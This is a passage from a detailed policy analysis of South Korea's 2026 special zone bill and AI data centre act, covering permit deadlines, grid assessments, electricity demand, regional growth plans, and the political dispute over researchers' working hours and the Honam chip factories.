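The last step is the time-out rule, which sets a review period of 90 days for the energy use plan and 150 days for the grid impact assessment. Suppose a developer applies on 1 April 2027 and every office uses all its time. The ministry's review would end in mid-May. If the committee approved the application on 1 June, the energy use plan would time out at the end of August and the grid impact assessment at the end of October, seven months after the application.

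The rule in the data centre act limits how far an agency's review can overrun. It does not shorten the review itself, so its benefit depends on how often agencies now miss their deadlines. Under the zone bill's deemed permits, agencies would probably have only 20 days to object. The data centre act gives them far longer, but an agency that still has doubts on the last day must refuse the permit or let the project through.

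Critics worry most about fire. Data centres hold large batteries, and the fire authorities must consent to the building permit. At a forum in April, speakers warned that the time-out rule could make this consent a formality, according to Bizhankook's *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly*. Lee Sun-mi of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, expected overworked agencies to rush their reviews or let permits through by default.

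The Assembly responded to this objection by adding a review by the National AI Strategy Committee. But under the draft decree, the committee acts before the agencies begin their reviews, so it cannot catch a fire plan that nobody examines afterwards. Reviewing the permits that are approved automatically when the deadline passes would address the objection better, at least for fire safety.

### The grid impact assessment

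Before building, a large electricity user must show how its demand would affect the surrounding power grid. The government began testing this grid impact assessment in August 2024 because data centres were crowding into areas where the grid was short of capacity. Businesses disliked the idea from the start, and the Asia Business Daily headline *Evaluation from Establishment to Employment and Finance... "Virtually a Ban Law"* reflects their complaint. Data centres make up 93 percent of the electricity demand in applications for the assessment, according to *“AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026).

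The climate and energy ministry's permanent rules took effect on 16 November 2026. 이준희 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*, described the scoring:

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 55 | Spare supply (25), how hard it is to secure more (20), steps to limit the effect on the grid (10) |
| Non-technical | 45 | Electricity self-sufficiency, economic and social benefit, fit with power policy, contribution to national policy (10 each), stability of the project (5) |

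Bonuses and deductions can change the total. The pass mark is 70, or 75 for data centres in the capital region, where the ministry wants fewer. The industry called the higher mark unfair because it applies to no other kind of business. Full technical marks alone, before any bonus, are not enough to pass, so a centre that the grid could easily supply might still fail because officials saw too little economic benefit in it. This partly supports the complaint that the assessment does more than protect the grid.

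The data centre act waives the assessment for smaller centres outside the capital region and leaves the size limit to the decree. In October the government was still only considering a partial waiver, which it justified by the spare power in the provinces. The November draft sets the limit at 50 MW of contracted power for new centres, extensions and conversions. According to *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화* (강, 2026), officials had considered 100 MW but worried about how such large sites would affect regional grids. The limit is the same throughout the provinces, whether or not the local grid has spare power.

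Many of the planned centres are too big for the waiver. The trial phase covered 64 data centre projects outside the capital region with a combined demand of 7 gigawatts (GW), an average of 109 MW each. A few very large projects may be raising that average, so the waiver could still cover a good number of projects, but a much smaller share of the electricity. The waiver also gives developers a reason to split a 100 MW project in two, and neither 박 nor 강 mentions a rule against that.

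Larger centres would get less relief. Those in the megaproject, and those that use the single application, would be assessed first. In special zones under the data centre act, centres of any size would face only the technical part of the assessment. This seems sensible, because it keeps the questions about the grid and drops the ones about economic merit. The climate ministry still has to amend its rules to allow this, and presumably to set a new pass mark, since the current one is 70 points and the technical part is worth only 55.

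The September draft had no rule to stop developers from reserving good sites and grid capacity that they never used. The November version requires a developer to name a construction start date within a year of registering the project. The science ministry says it may propose further legislation if market conditions require it, so a promised date may not be enough.

### Parking spaces and artworks

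South Korea sets the number of parking spaces a building needs by its floor area, and large buildings must also install works of art. Both rules suit offices better than data centres. On 23 October the government announced that it would stop counting unstaffed rooms, such as those for servers, cooling and power equipment, in the floor area used to set the parking requirement. 김 reported that this could reduce the requirement to as little as a third of its current level. A building would get that reduction if such rooms took up two-thirds of its floor area.

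The draft decree, which came four weeks later, instead cuts the parking requirement by 20 percent and lets provinces and large cities relax it by up to a further 50 percent through local ordinances. It excludes server and cooling rooms from the floor area only when applying the artwork rule, and in the capital region it excludes just half of the server rooms.

Under the plan the government announced in October, a data centre that now needs 300 parking spaces could have needed only 100. The draft decree would automatically lower the number only to 240. Local authorities could then lower it by ordinance to 120 or 90, depending on whether the further 50 percent cut applies to the reduced number or the original one.

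### Planned centres and the electricity they would use

Large totals have been reported, but few individual sites have a published size. The clearest exception is in Ulsan, an industrial city in the southeast, where SK has started building a 100 MW centre due to open in 2027. The figures below overlap, so their sum would overstate the total.

| Project or plan | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SK in Ulsan, first phase | 100 MW | Under construction, due to open in 2027 |
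| SK in Ulsan, expansion | 900 MW | Planned, no date given |
| SK, all sites | 5 GW by 2029, 15 GW by 2035 | Company target |
| Trial grid assessments outside the capital region | 7 GW | 64 projects, at various stages |
| AI data centres nationally | 8.4 GW by 2029 | Figure that civic groups used to estimate emissions |

To meet its 2029 target, SK would have about three years to build the equivalent of fifty data centres the size of the one it is now building. Permits are unlikely to be the only obstacle, and in July the company also asked for more help with power supply.

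A megawatt measures the rate at which a centre uses electricity, so its yearly consumption depends on how close to full power it runs. A 100 MW centre running at full power all year would use 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Real centres run somewhat below their maximum, and at an average of 80 percent the figure would be about 700 GWh, as much as 195,000 households use if each consumes 300 kilowatt-hours a month. The science ministry estimates that a centre meeting its design standard would in practice use 1.3 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment. Of the 700 GWh, roughly 520 would therefore go to computing and 180 to cooling and other needs.

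On the same assumption, 8.4 GW of data centres would use about 59 terawatt-hours a year, more than a tenth of the roughly 550 that South Korea now consumes. Civic groups called the plan a "climate bomb" the day after Lee presented it. They estimated that the centres would add 85 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2035 (정종오, 2026, *환경·자원 무한 공급, 3대 메가 프로젝트 '유감'*). If all the centres ran from 2030 to 2035, the estimate would equal about 0.24 tonnes per megawatt-hour, less than an efficient gas-fired plant emits, so it is not extreme if the centres open on schedule. If SK and the others build more slowly, electricity use and emissions will both be lower.

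### What the zone bill would add

The data centre act already provides for its own special zones, which must be outside the capital region. Local governments apply, the science ministry reviews each application within 90 days, and the National AI Strategy Committee must approve it before the ministry designates the zone. The ministry aims to designate zones in the first half of 2027, according to *AI데이터센터 인허가 일괄처리…내년 상반기 ‘AIDC 특구’ 지정* (송, 2026). The first super-regional zones have the same target date, so a province could be preparing applications to two ministries at once, possibly for the same land.

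| | Data centre act | Zone bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force from 10 March 2027 | Five bills awaiting committee review |
| Designated by | Science ministry | Industry minister |
| Permits | Single application with a time-out rule | Deemed permits |
| Buildings | Fewer parking spaces and artworks | More floor space on the same land |
| Financial help | Lower development charges, infrastructure, loan guarantees | Subsidies, state investment, tax relief, loan guarantees |

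The zone bill and the data centre act overlap most in permits, infrastructure and loan guarantees. The government based the data centre reforms it announced in October on the act, although it promoted the zone bill at the same meeting. The zone bill would add a shorter environmental impact assessment, denser building, homes for employees and the requested suspension of rules that neither law covers. Data centres need little employee housing. The new subsidy could be worth more, but it is meant for each region's chosen industries, so a region that has not chosen data centres may be unable to offer it to them.

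Officials have yet to explain which procedure would apply to a data centre in both kinds of zone. Agencies get their full review periods under one procedure but may get 20 days under the other. Presumably a developer would pick whichever procedure suits each permit, unless the final bill prevents it.

Both laws let companies buy renewable power more directly, but neither gives developers what they asked for on gas. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee removed a clause from the data centre act that would have let centres in the provinces buy from gas-fired plants too, over concern that tying such plants to single customers could make the national grid harder to run. Jeong Jin-wook's planned bill on cheaper electricity would reopen the question for plants that produce both heat and power.

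### Objections to the data centres

The science ministry justifies the parking rule on the grounds that a data centre has few workers and visitors for its size. That makes it hard to argue that a centre will bring many permanent jobs to a province. The ministry looks to suppliers instead, and plans a programme of about 200 billion won in 2027 for Korean makers of data centre equipment and software, with sites where they can test their products. This could create skilled work, though not necessarily in the towns that host the centres.

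한겨레21's *데이터센터가 많다고 AI 강국이 아니다* (2026) argued that foreign technology companies would benefit from the centres while South Korea bore the noise and the shortages of power and groundwater. Co-location centres do aim to attract such companies as tenants, and the science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, counts the foreign investment as one of the act's benefits. Both claims can be true. Whether a particular town gains overall depends on the taxes and local benefits it obtains, for which there are no figures yet.

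Kim Chul-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute objected in the spring to exempting data centres in the provinces from the grid assessment. He argued that the country has enough power overall, and that the transmission bottleneck in the capital region does not justify excessive privileges elsewhere. He also warned that society would bear the loss if a centre failed after relying cheaply on the public grid. The 50 MW limit addresses much of this objection, because the largest centres would still face at least the technical assessment. However, several 50 MW centres on one weak line could still cause problems that the waived assessment would have detected.

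Environmental groups also wanted the act to require renewable energy and set efficiency standards. Bizhankook contrasted the act with German law, which requires large new data centres to run entirely on renewable power by 2027. South Korea's act only makes renewable power easier to buy. The draft decree partly meets the demand for efficiency standards by setting a ratio of 1.5, but a centre that misses it loses only the act's benefits and can still be built under the ordinary rules.

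Neighbours also object to data centres, so far most visibly in Seoul. About 20 people were protesting every morning outside the Geumcheon district office in October, according to The Korea Times' *'Why not Gangnam?'* (2026). Under the data centre act, the government "may" set standards for hearing residents, and the ministry plans to issue guidelines in the first half of 2027. The ministry has also made its special zones conditional on a plan for sharing benefits with local people.

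Ten lawmakers, led by Chae Hyun-il of the ruling DPK, consider this too weak. Their amendment would require a separate permit from the governor or mayor for large centres, after residents have seen the plans and given their views. Chae's Seoul constituency has four data centres, with nine more expected, according to *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?* (최효경, 2026). Companies replied that another permit without clear criteria or a deadline would defeat the purpose of the act. Their concern about the deadline is reasonable, but the lawmakers could add one. The amendment also does not define "large", so it could cover the centres in Seoul that prompted it, the much bigger ones in the provinces, or both.

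## The government's case: speed and growth outside Seoul

Lee and his ministers argue that South Korea needs the zone bill to build chip factories and AI facilities faster than its rivals, and to build them away from Seoul. Kim Min-seok, the DPK's leader, made both arguments to party leaders on 21 October, when he made the bill the party's top legislative priority. He wanted it to win a global technology war and to overcome the crisis of "regional extinction", the ageing and emptying of provincial towns.

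No official seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements since June fit together roughly like this:

1. The race in chips and AI rewards whoever builds first.
2. South Korean procedures run one after another, which costs years.
3. Growth confined to the capital region weakens the whole country and empties the rest of it.
4. Companies will not move to the provinces without exceptional terms.
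5. The state should therefore relax many rules together, by law, in chosen regions.

The argument's premises are factual claims that evidence could support or undermine, though how much the country should spend to sustain provincial towns is also a question of values. The argument depends on both the need for speed and concern for the provinces. The need for speed alone would justify faster permits everywhere, including around Yongin, where the chip makers already are, while concern for the provinces alone would justify generous terms there but not urgency.

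### Why speed matters

Lee described the race most fully at the first review meeting, on 6 July. He said that countries were in an all-out contest on which their fortunes depended, and that whoever got ahead first seemed to win. On 10 August he went further and asked for a 전격전, the Korean word for blitzkrieg, which the English reports translated as "the speed of lightning". He wanted the Honam factories to go up as quickly as those in Kumamoto, the Japanese prefecture where the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC built a plant in about two years. He also told officials to treat the next 12 months as their "golden time".

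The government has been most specific about robots. In June it called the next three years critical for leadership in physical AI and aimed to make South Korea the world's top power in the field by 2030, according to *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*. Ahn Hong-sang, the industry ministry's head of semiconductor policy, said competition in chips was increasingly about speed, 김 reported.

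People will be able to check the three-year claim afterwards, but the claim about chips is vaguer. The Honam factories cannot run at full scale before about 2029, and Lee did not explain in these speeches what the country would lose if they took until 2031. If they are delayed, Samsung and SK hynix could miss several years of high prices, or lose very little if their rivals are also slow to expand.

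Lee blames much of the lost time on officials who finish procedure A before they start B, and B before C. He said that one Yongin industrial park took six years from the choice of site to groundbreaking, and that people considered this fast. At the July meeting he asked officials to:

- run all procedures in parallel unless the law forbids it
- reuse the results of an earlier environmental assessment of the same area, and greatly shorten new ones
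- begin compulsory purchase of land alongside negotiations, so that owners who hold out for more money cannot stop a project
- make sure that local governments, which handle many of the permits, do not cause delays.

Lee has less patience with local governments that refuse to cooperate. On 4 August he complained that Muan, a county in South Jeolla, would not accept the Gwangju air base (문, 2026, *3대 메가 '속도전' 나선 李…10일 2차 민관합동 점검회의*). He believes a region should cooperate with a national policy that benefits it without requiring something else in return.

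The industry ministry wants to cut the time it takes to build an industrial park for chip makers from more than ten years to five by handling permits, compensation and design at the same time. But this fast track is in an amendment to the law on industrial sites, filed in July, which could pass even if the zone bill failed.

Most of what Lee asked for on 6 July also needs no new law. He told officials to do what the law already allows, and argued that its original intent was for both kinds of land purchase to start together. The zone bill is necessary where a statute requires a separate permit or a full-length assessment, because a president can tell an agency to work faster but cannot waive the law it applies. The need for speed therefore supports the deemed permits and the shorter environmental assessment more than it supports the rest of the bill.

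### Rules no stricter than those of competitors

In April, at the first full meeting of the Regulatory Rationalization Committee, Lee set the principle that South Korea's rules should match those of competing countries. Officials followed it in the industry reforms they announced on 23 October, 김 reported. Some of the changes for chip makers are very specific:

- A factory could store different high-pressure gases together if they do not react with each other.
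- It could get permission for all its gas cylinder cabinets at once.
- A bonded factory (one that processes goods under customs control) far from a port or airport could file its export declaration while the goods are on the way there.

This principle is easy to defend, since a strict Korean rule needs a justification if a rival country makes the same chips safely under a simpler one. It is harder to apply across 320 exemptions, because competitors' rules differ. A ministry that copied the loosest rule from a different country each time would end up with a looser rulebook than any competitor's. Officials could address this worry by publishing the foreign rule beside each exemption, but 김's account of the October briefing mentions no such comparison.

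Lee calls his approach "rationalisation" and distinguishes it from deregulation. At the committee's October meeting he said the state should keep, and even strengthen, rules that protect life, safety, property and fair dealing. He wanted to remove rules that exist for officials' convenience or hold back new industries. 박 reported that the environment was also among the values reform must not damage.

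Lee also told the committee that the number of rules it changed mattered, but so did the investment, start-ups and jobs that followed. That is a sensible test, but the government has not yet applied it to the zone bill. At the same meeting, Lee promised to deal with permit problems himself. This may help the largest projects more than any clause in the bill, but a president can do it for only a few projects.

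The government has tied these reforms to targets of 3 percent potential growth a year, a place among the world's four largest exporters and a national income of $50,000 per person, according to 전자신문's *[ET시론] “대체불가 대한민국, 규제합리화가 여는 길”…성장엔 날개를, 안전엔 실효성을, 민생엔 체감을* (2026), an opinion column.

### Five poles and three special provinces

The government's case for regional growth starts with the capital region, which holds 50.8 percent of the population on 11.8 percent of the land. By comparison, 안 noted that about 30 percent of Japan's people live in the Tokyo area, 19 percent of France's in the Paris region and 14 percent of Britain's in London. Part of the difference comes from where the boundaries are drawn, since the Paris region covers only about 2 percent of France, but South Korea's population is still unusually concentrated.

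In a policy meeting on 4 August, Lee called concentration the root of all the capital region's troubles, including its house prices. In October he described a vicious circle in which Seoul's growth and the decline of the provinces reinforce each other. 안 (2026), in *[ET시론] 기업이 달려오고 인재가 모여드는 5극3특 성장엔진*, a column in favour of the policy, explains how this could happen even if everyone acts sensibly. Companies invest where business is best and workers move to where the jobs are, which attracts more of both. The result is expensive housing and congestion in one region, and a shrinking industrial base in the others.

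The government's answer is "five poles and three special provinces" (5극3특), Lee's programme of five super-regions and three self-governing provinces. Each pole is meant to be large enough to support whole industries. On 26 August industry minister Kim Jung-kwan announced the 25 "growth engines", three or four for every region except the capital, which 헤럴드경제 미주판's *지방 성장 주도 ‘25개 엔진’ 선정…서남권 반도체·동남권 제조 AI 벨트* (2026) listed in full:

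| Region | Growth engines |
|---|---|
| Centre | Displays and semiconductors; biopharmaceuticals and materials; batteries; defence and transport systems |
| Southwest | Power systems; semiconductor manufacturing; AI self-driving; vaccines and precision medicine |
| Daegu and North Gyeongsang | Semiconductor materials and parts; battery materials and recycling; vehicle parts; AI robots |
| Southeast | Shipbuilding and shipping; aerospace and defence; vehicle manufacturing; nuclear power and energy |
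| North Jeolla | Green hydrogen; robot manufacturing; agricultural and life-science biotechnology |
| Gangwon | Biotechnology and medical devices; special semiconductors and ceramics; clean resources and tourism |
| Jeju | Renewable energy systems; small satellites; biotechnology for wellness |

The capital region is absent, which suggests that "one zone in each region" means seven zones rather than eight. No region's list includes data centres. The ministry says that AI applies to every region, but it is unclear whether that is enough to qualify data centres for the growth-engine subsidy.

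안 writes in the column that the policy will not scatter similar industries around the country. The table only partly supports this. Four of the seven regions have some form of semiconductors, and five have biotechnology or medicine. The regions do divide some of the work, with chip factories in the southwest and chip materials around Daegu, but the list also looks like the result of bargaining in which every region got something.

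The ministry chose the industries based on planned company investment (including the megaprojects), regional strengths, growth potential and fit with national strategy. Using the companies' plans makes the industries more likely to arrive. It will also make the policy's success harder to measure, because companies had already promised some of the factories that will later open in the zones.

Speed and regional balance can also conflict. If only speed mattered, the best site would be wherever building could begin soonest, and the air force will not leave the Gwangju base until 2028. Lee's solution is to start on land beside the base before the move. The government could add that building in the capital region would also be slow because the grid there is short of capacity. But it has not compared how long the same four factories would take in each place, so the claim that Honam is compatible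 with winning the race is mostly unsupported.

### Why companies would need exceptional terms

Governments have previously tried to spread growth by restricting development around Seoul and appealing to people's attachment to their home towns. The column argues that restrictions rarely push companies into the provinces and that loyalty does not keep young people there. A region needs a large "anchor" company, whose investment attracts suppliers, technology and skilled workers.

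The government also thinks earlier programmes failed because each ministry held its own budget and ran separate projects, according to 안 (2026), in *[지방시대 新성장엔진]'7대 정책패키지'…앵커기업 유치부터 정주까지 원스톱 지원*. This is its best reason for putting so much into one law, because a company that gets cheap land from one ministry but no engineers from another will stay where it is.

Besides the new subsidy, the August plan would send at least 80 trillion won from the National Growth Fund to the provinces. The ministry says this is 40 percent of the fund, which implies a total of about 200 trillion won, compared with the original target of 150 trillion. Companies in the provinces would also receive up to 50 percent in additional tax credits, depending on the region, for research, investment and domestic production. These benefits appear to depend on a company's region rather than on whether it is inside a zone.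 If so, the government could offer much of its exceptional treatment without the 320 exemptions, and the case for the exemptions depends on money alone not being enough.

Local governments are already counting on the special zones and the ministry's support packages. Busan Metropolitan City's *Busan, Ulsan and Gyeongsangnam-do Select Four Growth Engines for the Southeast Region* (2026) promised "full-scale support" through both, eight weeks before the bill was filed.

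Lee and Kim know that a centre-left party will have to explain why it is helping the country's richest companies. On 10 August Lee warned against "K-shaped growth", in which some people and firms rise while others fall. He wanted state support to reach suppliers of materials, parts and equipment, and asked ministries to prevent the gains from going only to certain companies or regions. The same day, Kang Hoon-sik announced a new fund and schemes to share the gains. In an interview on the party's YouTube channel, Kim said that growth at the top had almost stopped trickling down and that the DPK had to restore the connection. He promised three social policies alongside the three megaprojects.

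These are still mostly intentions. Lee asked Samsung and SK hynix for "special attention" to sharing their gains, but the request is not binding.

### Lee's reply on his motives

The PPP suspected that the projects were meant to boost Lee's popularity. Lee replied on X on 4 July that he would have launched them before the 3 June local elections if he had wanted to manage his approval ratings. He added that he had dreamed of such a plan since before he took office and cared more about results that improved people's lives, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says mega development projects are for future, not approval ratings* (2026).

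The timing is evidence against an election motive, though perhaps the companies were not ready by June. It is not evidence against the separate accusation about the DPK's convention in August. Lee's motives hardly matter for most of the case, because a deemed permit saves the same time whatever they are. They matter more for the pledges, because companies that promised factories to please the president are more likely to drop them when he leaves office or chip prices fall.

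### Disagreement inside the government

No prominent cabinet member seems to oppose the zones themselves. The dispute is over the labour exemptions, especially whether to lift the 52-hour weekly limit for some researchers.

Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, thinks the system should not forcibly stop young people who want to work. He would change the rules on working hours in research, start-ups and advanced industry generally. Labour minister Kim Young-hoon recalled that, during the debate on an earlier semiconductor law, supporters of an exemption from the limit on hours said that the law without one would be like a bean-paste bun without the filling. He pointed out that the major chip makers have since made enormous profits under the limit.

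The labour minister denies that this rule is slowing the country down, but he could accept the rest of the government's case, including the claim that the country is in a race. His evidence gives some support to his view, but high chip prices can produce large profits even when a company's research is behind schedule.

문 expected Lee to settle the matter in August. The president's office said only that it had not discussed the clause in detail, and Lee left the decision open. Kim Min-seok has since promised a "reasonable alternative" that would damage neither the value of labour nor the country's competitiveness, but he has not described it. The DPK's two versions of the bill keep both ministers' positions under consideration. The labour exemptions were not on the agenda when the Regulatory Rationalization Committee met on 23 October, and the labour ministry did not attend the press briefing.

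## Business groups and the conservative opposition: the law should go further

The employers' associations accept most of the government's case and want the Assembly to pass the law quickly, but they object to the DPK's second version, which lacks the labour exemptions. The PPP wants the exemptions too, but it also spent June attacking the choice of Honam for the chip factories. The associations did not address that choice in their October statements.

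### What the associations want and what they offer

Six associations usually speak together for Korean business: the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry ("the Chamber"), the Korea Enterprises Federation (KEF), the Federation of Korean Industries, the Korea International Trade Association, and the federations of small and of mid-sized firms. They issued a joint statement on 20 October welcoming the first version of the law, which Park Sang-hyuk filed that day. They called the news of a version without labour exemptions "very regrettable" and said such a version could make the law's purpose hard to achieve, 박 reported.

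The associations said three of the exemptions were essential to competing abroad: relief from the limit on researchers' working hours, a longer period over which staff on flexible schedules can average their hours, and longer fixed-term contracts. They said they would try to invest and hire more in the provinces.

They also responded to the unions' fear that the exemptions would make long hours permanent and push down pay. They said employers would negotiate "reasonable" rewards with the workers concerned, including changes to the pay system, and look for ways to protect their health, because these workers were the source of their companies' competitiveness. The statement contained no figures, no minimum rest period and no promise to put any of this into the law.

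Lee seems to want something firmer. On 23 October he said that the real issue was workers' health and that premium pay was a precondition for extra hours, according to the news site 프레시안. He added that the problem was trust and that he would handle the matter himself. A premium is a fixed addition for each extra hour, whereas a reformed pay system could mean a bonus the employer sets afterwards. The two sides could therefore agree on "fair reward" while meaning different things.

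Even supporters of the exemption have asked employers for more than employers have offered. Financial News' *To Make Mega Special Zones a Success* (2026), an editorial, supports the exemption but also calls for guaranteed periods of consecutive rest and performance-based pay. In August the country's society of semiconductor engineers, whose president is the former science minister Choi Ki-young, backed the zone law and more flexible hours for researchers, as 박 reported. But the society warned that companies would lose good people unless they took more care over fair pay and health. It argued that researchers may need to work more than 52 hours in an intense week and fewer than 40 in a quiet one, which is a better reason to average hours over a longer period than to remove the limit.

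On 23 October, after the government announced its industry reforms, the Chamber and KEF issued statements with different emphases. Lee Jong-myung of the Chamber said the zones would succeed only if companies and skilled workers gathered there. He asked for a system no worse than those of competing countries and offered to report problems that officials could fix before the law passed. 권's account of his remarks does not mention working hours.

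KEF said success depended on "speed" and "flexibility". It listed the exemption for highly paid researchers first among the government measures it welcomed, although the government had only said it was considering it. KEF was either being hopeful or trying to make it harder for the government to drop the exemption.

KEF's July survey covered 468 companies with at least 50 employees in advanced technology. Two-thirds were willing to use the zones, and more than half chose flexible hours for researchers as the labour exemption they needed most. The companies were choosing among labour exemptions, so we can't tell from their answers how many would rank hours above land, electricity or a subsidy. The Financial News editorial therefore went too far when it concluded that working hours would decide whether the zones succeed.

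### What Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have asked for

The two companies whose factories made the law urgent have said little in public about what they want from it. They probably make their requests privately and through the associations. Chey Tae-won chairs both SK Group and the Chamber.

On 23 October the government promised to treat a whole chip estate as one bonded area, so that each factory would no longer have to renew its own customs licence every five to ten years. Few companies besides the big chip makers would notice the change, so presumably one of them asked for it. Jeong Jin-wook's planned bill is meant to restore requests from industry that the DPK dropped. Besides cheaper power, it would give companies in the zones preference under a scheme that lets conscripts work in industry instead of serving in the army, 김형구 reported.

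There is less sign that the two companies urgently need longer hours. The law already lets employers apply for special extended work. Labour minister Kim Young-hoon said in August that SK hynix had never applied, according to 권's *산업부 장관 "일할 의지 막지 말아야" vs 노동부 장관 "지금도 엄청난 이익* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Calls for Semiconductor Rule Relaxation, but Only 4 Applications Filed* (2026), citing labour ministry data, reported that companies filed only 62 applications across all chip research in a year and a half. Perhaps the companies find the procedure too cumbersome.

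Executives of smaller companies have been more direct. In February 2025 Lee Jang-gyu, head of the chip designer Telechips, said he wanted an environment "where we can work as much as we want", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Seong-dong*.

### The PPP's demand and its rival bill

The PPP wanted to exempt chip researchers from the 52-hour limit well before anyone proposed the zones. In November 2024, when it was the ruling party, it filed a chip bill that combined the exemption with permission for the government to subsidise chip companies. (Asia Business Daily's English report on the bill, *The Democratic Party Proposes Party Bill on Semiconductor Special Act*, has the wrong party in its headline.) By February 2025 the talks had stalled because the PPP insisted on a package that included the exemption, while the DPK would pass only the parts both parties supported. The Assembly passed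 a chip act in January 2026 without the exemption.

The party now sees a second chance because this time the DPK is divided. On 13 October Lee Chul-gyu, who had presented the 2024 bill, questioned the labour minister about the exemptions at a parliamentary audit. The minister replied that much needed careful review and that he would not decide the outcome before talking with unions and employers, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '호남 반도체' 주 52시간 예외 공방*. A week later, when Park filed his version, the PPP urged the DPK to change its position and accept the exemption. The PPP also criticised the two contradictory bills, and 뉴스핌 found similar complaints among the DPK's allies and inside the DPK.

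The PPP lawmaker Ko Dong-jin, who once ran Samsung Electronics' mobile business, filed a rival bill at the end of July. It deals only with working hours and would exempt chip researchers wherever they work. Ko called an exemption limited to the Honam zone regional favouritism and accused the DPK of a double standard, 이데일리 reported. The bills differ as follows:

| Bill | Chip researchers in a zone | Chip researchers in Yongin | Robot researchers in a zone |
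|---|---|---|---|
| Park Sang-hyuk (DPK) | Exempt if highly paid | 52-hour limit | Exempt if highly paid |
| Choi Ki-sang (DPK) | 52-hour limit | 52-hour limit | 52-hour limit |
| Ko Dong-jin (PPP) | Exempt | Exempt | 52-hour limit |

Ko's bill would matter more to the chip makers in the short run because its exemption would cover their researchers at once. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix do most of their research in Gyeonggi Province, and the Honam factories don't exist yet, so Park's exemption would cover few chip researchers until the companies moved laboratories south.

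An exemption that applies everywhere gives companies no reason to leave the capital region. The DPK has argued both that the exemption would draw companies out of the region and that it would help Korean chip makers compete with foreign ones. The first aim requires limiting the exemption to the zones, but the second gives little reason to do so. Ko's bill makes it harder for the DPK to keep using both arguments.

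The Financial News editorial has the same difficulty. It asks the government to consider extending the exemption to Yongin and the rest of the chip industry, partly to avoid disputes over fairness, but it also says the zones must offer companies more than the capital region does. Even with the wider exemption, the zones could still offer more through subsidies and cheap land, though at a cost to the treasury.

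On labour and safety, the editorial also goes further than either party's bill. It suggests considering companies' requests for easier hiring of foreign workers and for a delay in applying the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, under which executives can go to prison over deaths at work. Such a delay would be hard to reconcile with Lee's promise to keep, and even strengthen, rules that protect life.

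### Did politics choose the site?

The PPP's other argument, which predates the zone bill, is about the megaprojects. On 25 June, four days before the companies presented their plans, PPP lawmakers from Daegu and North Gyeongsang held a press conference to oppose the Honam cluster. They said that industrial policy should follow fairness, competitiveness and "market principles", and that the government's role was to support companies' decisions, according to Asia Business Daily's *People Power Party TK Lawmakers Oppose*. Ahn Cheol-soo, also of the PPP, asked whether a president could order a private company to invest hundreds of trillions of won in a particular region, Herald Business reported.

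The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, called the decision "arm-twisting", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *Seoul Bets Big* (2026). Han Dong-hoon, a former PPP leader who is now an independent, argued that when politicians pick the site of a strategic industry first, the country can lose both regional balance and competitiveness.

*Opposition* (Park and Sim, 2026) reports that some of the opposition described the plan as a manoeuvre to bring down Jeong Cheong-rae, whose camp was fighting Lee's for control of the DPK before the August convention. Honam is the DPK's stronghold and has many of its voting members, so the factories could plausibly have won Lee's camp votes there. By the end of August, Kim Min-seok, Lee's former prime minister, was leading the party. That fits the theory, but it is also consistent with Lee wanting the factories for the reasons he gave.

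On 26 June the PPP held a forum in the Assembly titled "Fourth-Rate Politics Is Holding Back First-Rate Companies". The chip makers and ministries it had invited did not attend. Financial News' *Honam Semiconductor Cluster Criticism Forum Held, but Companies and Government Ministries Absent* (2026) quoted the suggestion of pressure from the administration in its headline. Their absence is weak evidence of pressure, because a company about to announce its investment alongside the president would avoid an opposition forum whether or not anyone had pressured it.

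The DPK called the criticism "obstruction", according to Financial News' *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Over Honam Semiconductor Investment* (2026). Its lawmaker Lee Geon-tae said the cluster was a strategy for the whole country, Herald Business reported. He was particularly angry at a comparison with the Mir and K-Sports foundations, which large companies funded under President Park Geun-hye. The foundations were tied to a friend of Park's, and the scandal ended with the Constitutional Court removing Park from office in 2017. The comparison is poor because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix would own the factories they paid for.

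Another DPK lawmaker, Yoon Jun-byeong, replied that the two companies were not foolish. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the site is hopeless, but it doesn't rule out pressure. A sensible company might well accept its second choice of site if the state supplied the land, power and water, or if it feared displeasing the president. The companies have not published any comparisons of possible sites, which would help to settle the question.

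Both parties have a regional interest in where the factories go. Daegu and North Gyeongsang are as reliably conservative as Honam is liberal, and the lawmakers who appealed to market principles represent a region that did not get the factories. The PPP's own 2024 bill would have let the state subsidise chip makers, so the party accepts that government can steer the industry's investment with money. It objects to the state choosing the location. The zone bill partly avoids this objection, because any region can apply for a zone. 김형구 suggested that the DPK dropped the name "mega special zone" because some people thought a law tied to the megaprojects would look like a favour to Honam.

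Foley & Lardner advised foreign partners to treat the dispute as a risk, since later politicians could criticise or reopen commitments made alongside this government. Lee's term ends in 2030 and the air base is not due to be clear until late 2028, so his successor will probably have to see the Honam factories finished.

### The fear for Yongin

Han's warning about competitiveness points to another worry, that Honam will draw money, engineers and political attention away from the existing cluster at Yongin. This worry had some basis in June, when the draft enforcement decree of the January chip act excluded Greater Seoul from eligibility, which threatened the Yongin project. The government dropped the exclusion, and Yang (2026), in *Lawmaker Lee Eon-ju credited with pushing to drop Greater Seoul exclusion clause*, gave much of the credit to Lee, a DPK lawmaker.

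The government replies that Honam will be a second base alongside Yongin. Removing the clause supports this legally, but it does not create more engineers, and two companies building in both places will have to decide which factory gets the next production line. If chip prices stay high, they may be able to afford both. The first real sign of trouble would be a delay to a later phase at Yongin while work in Honam went ahead, and that could hardly appear before the air base begins to move in 2028.

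### Common ground with the government

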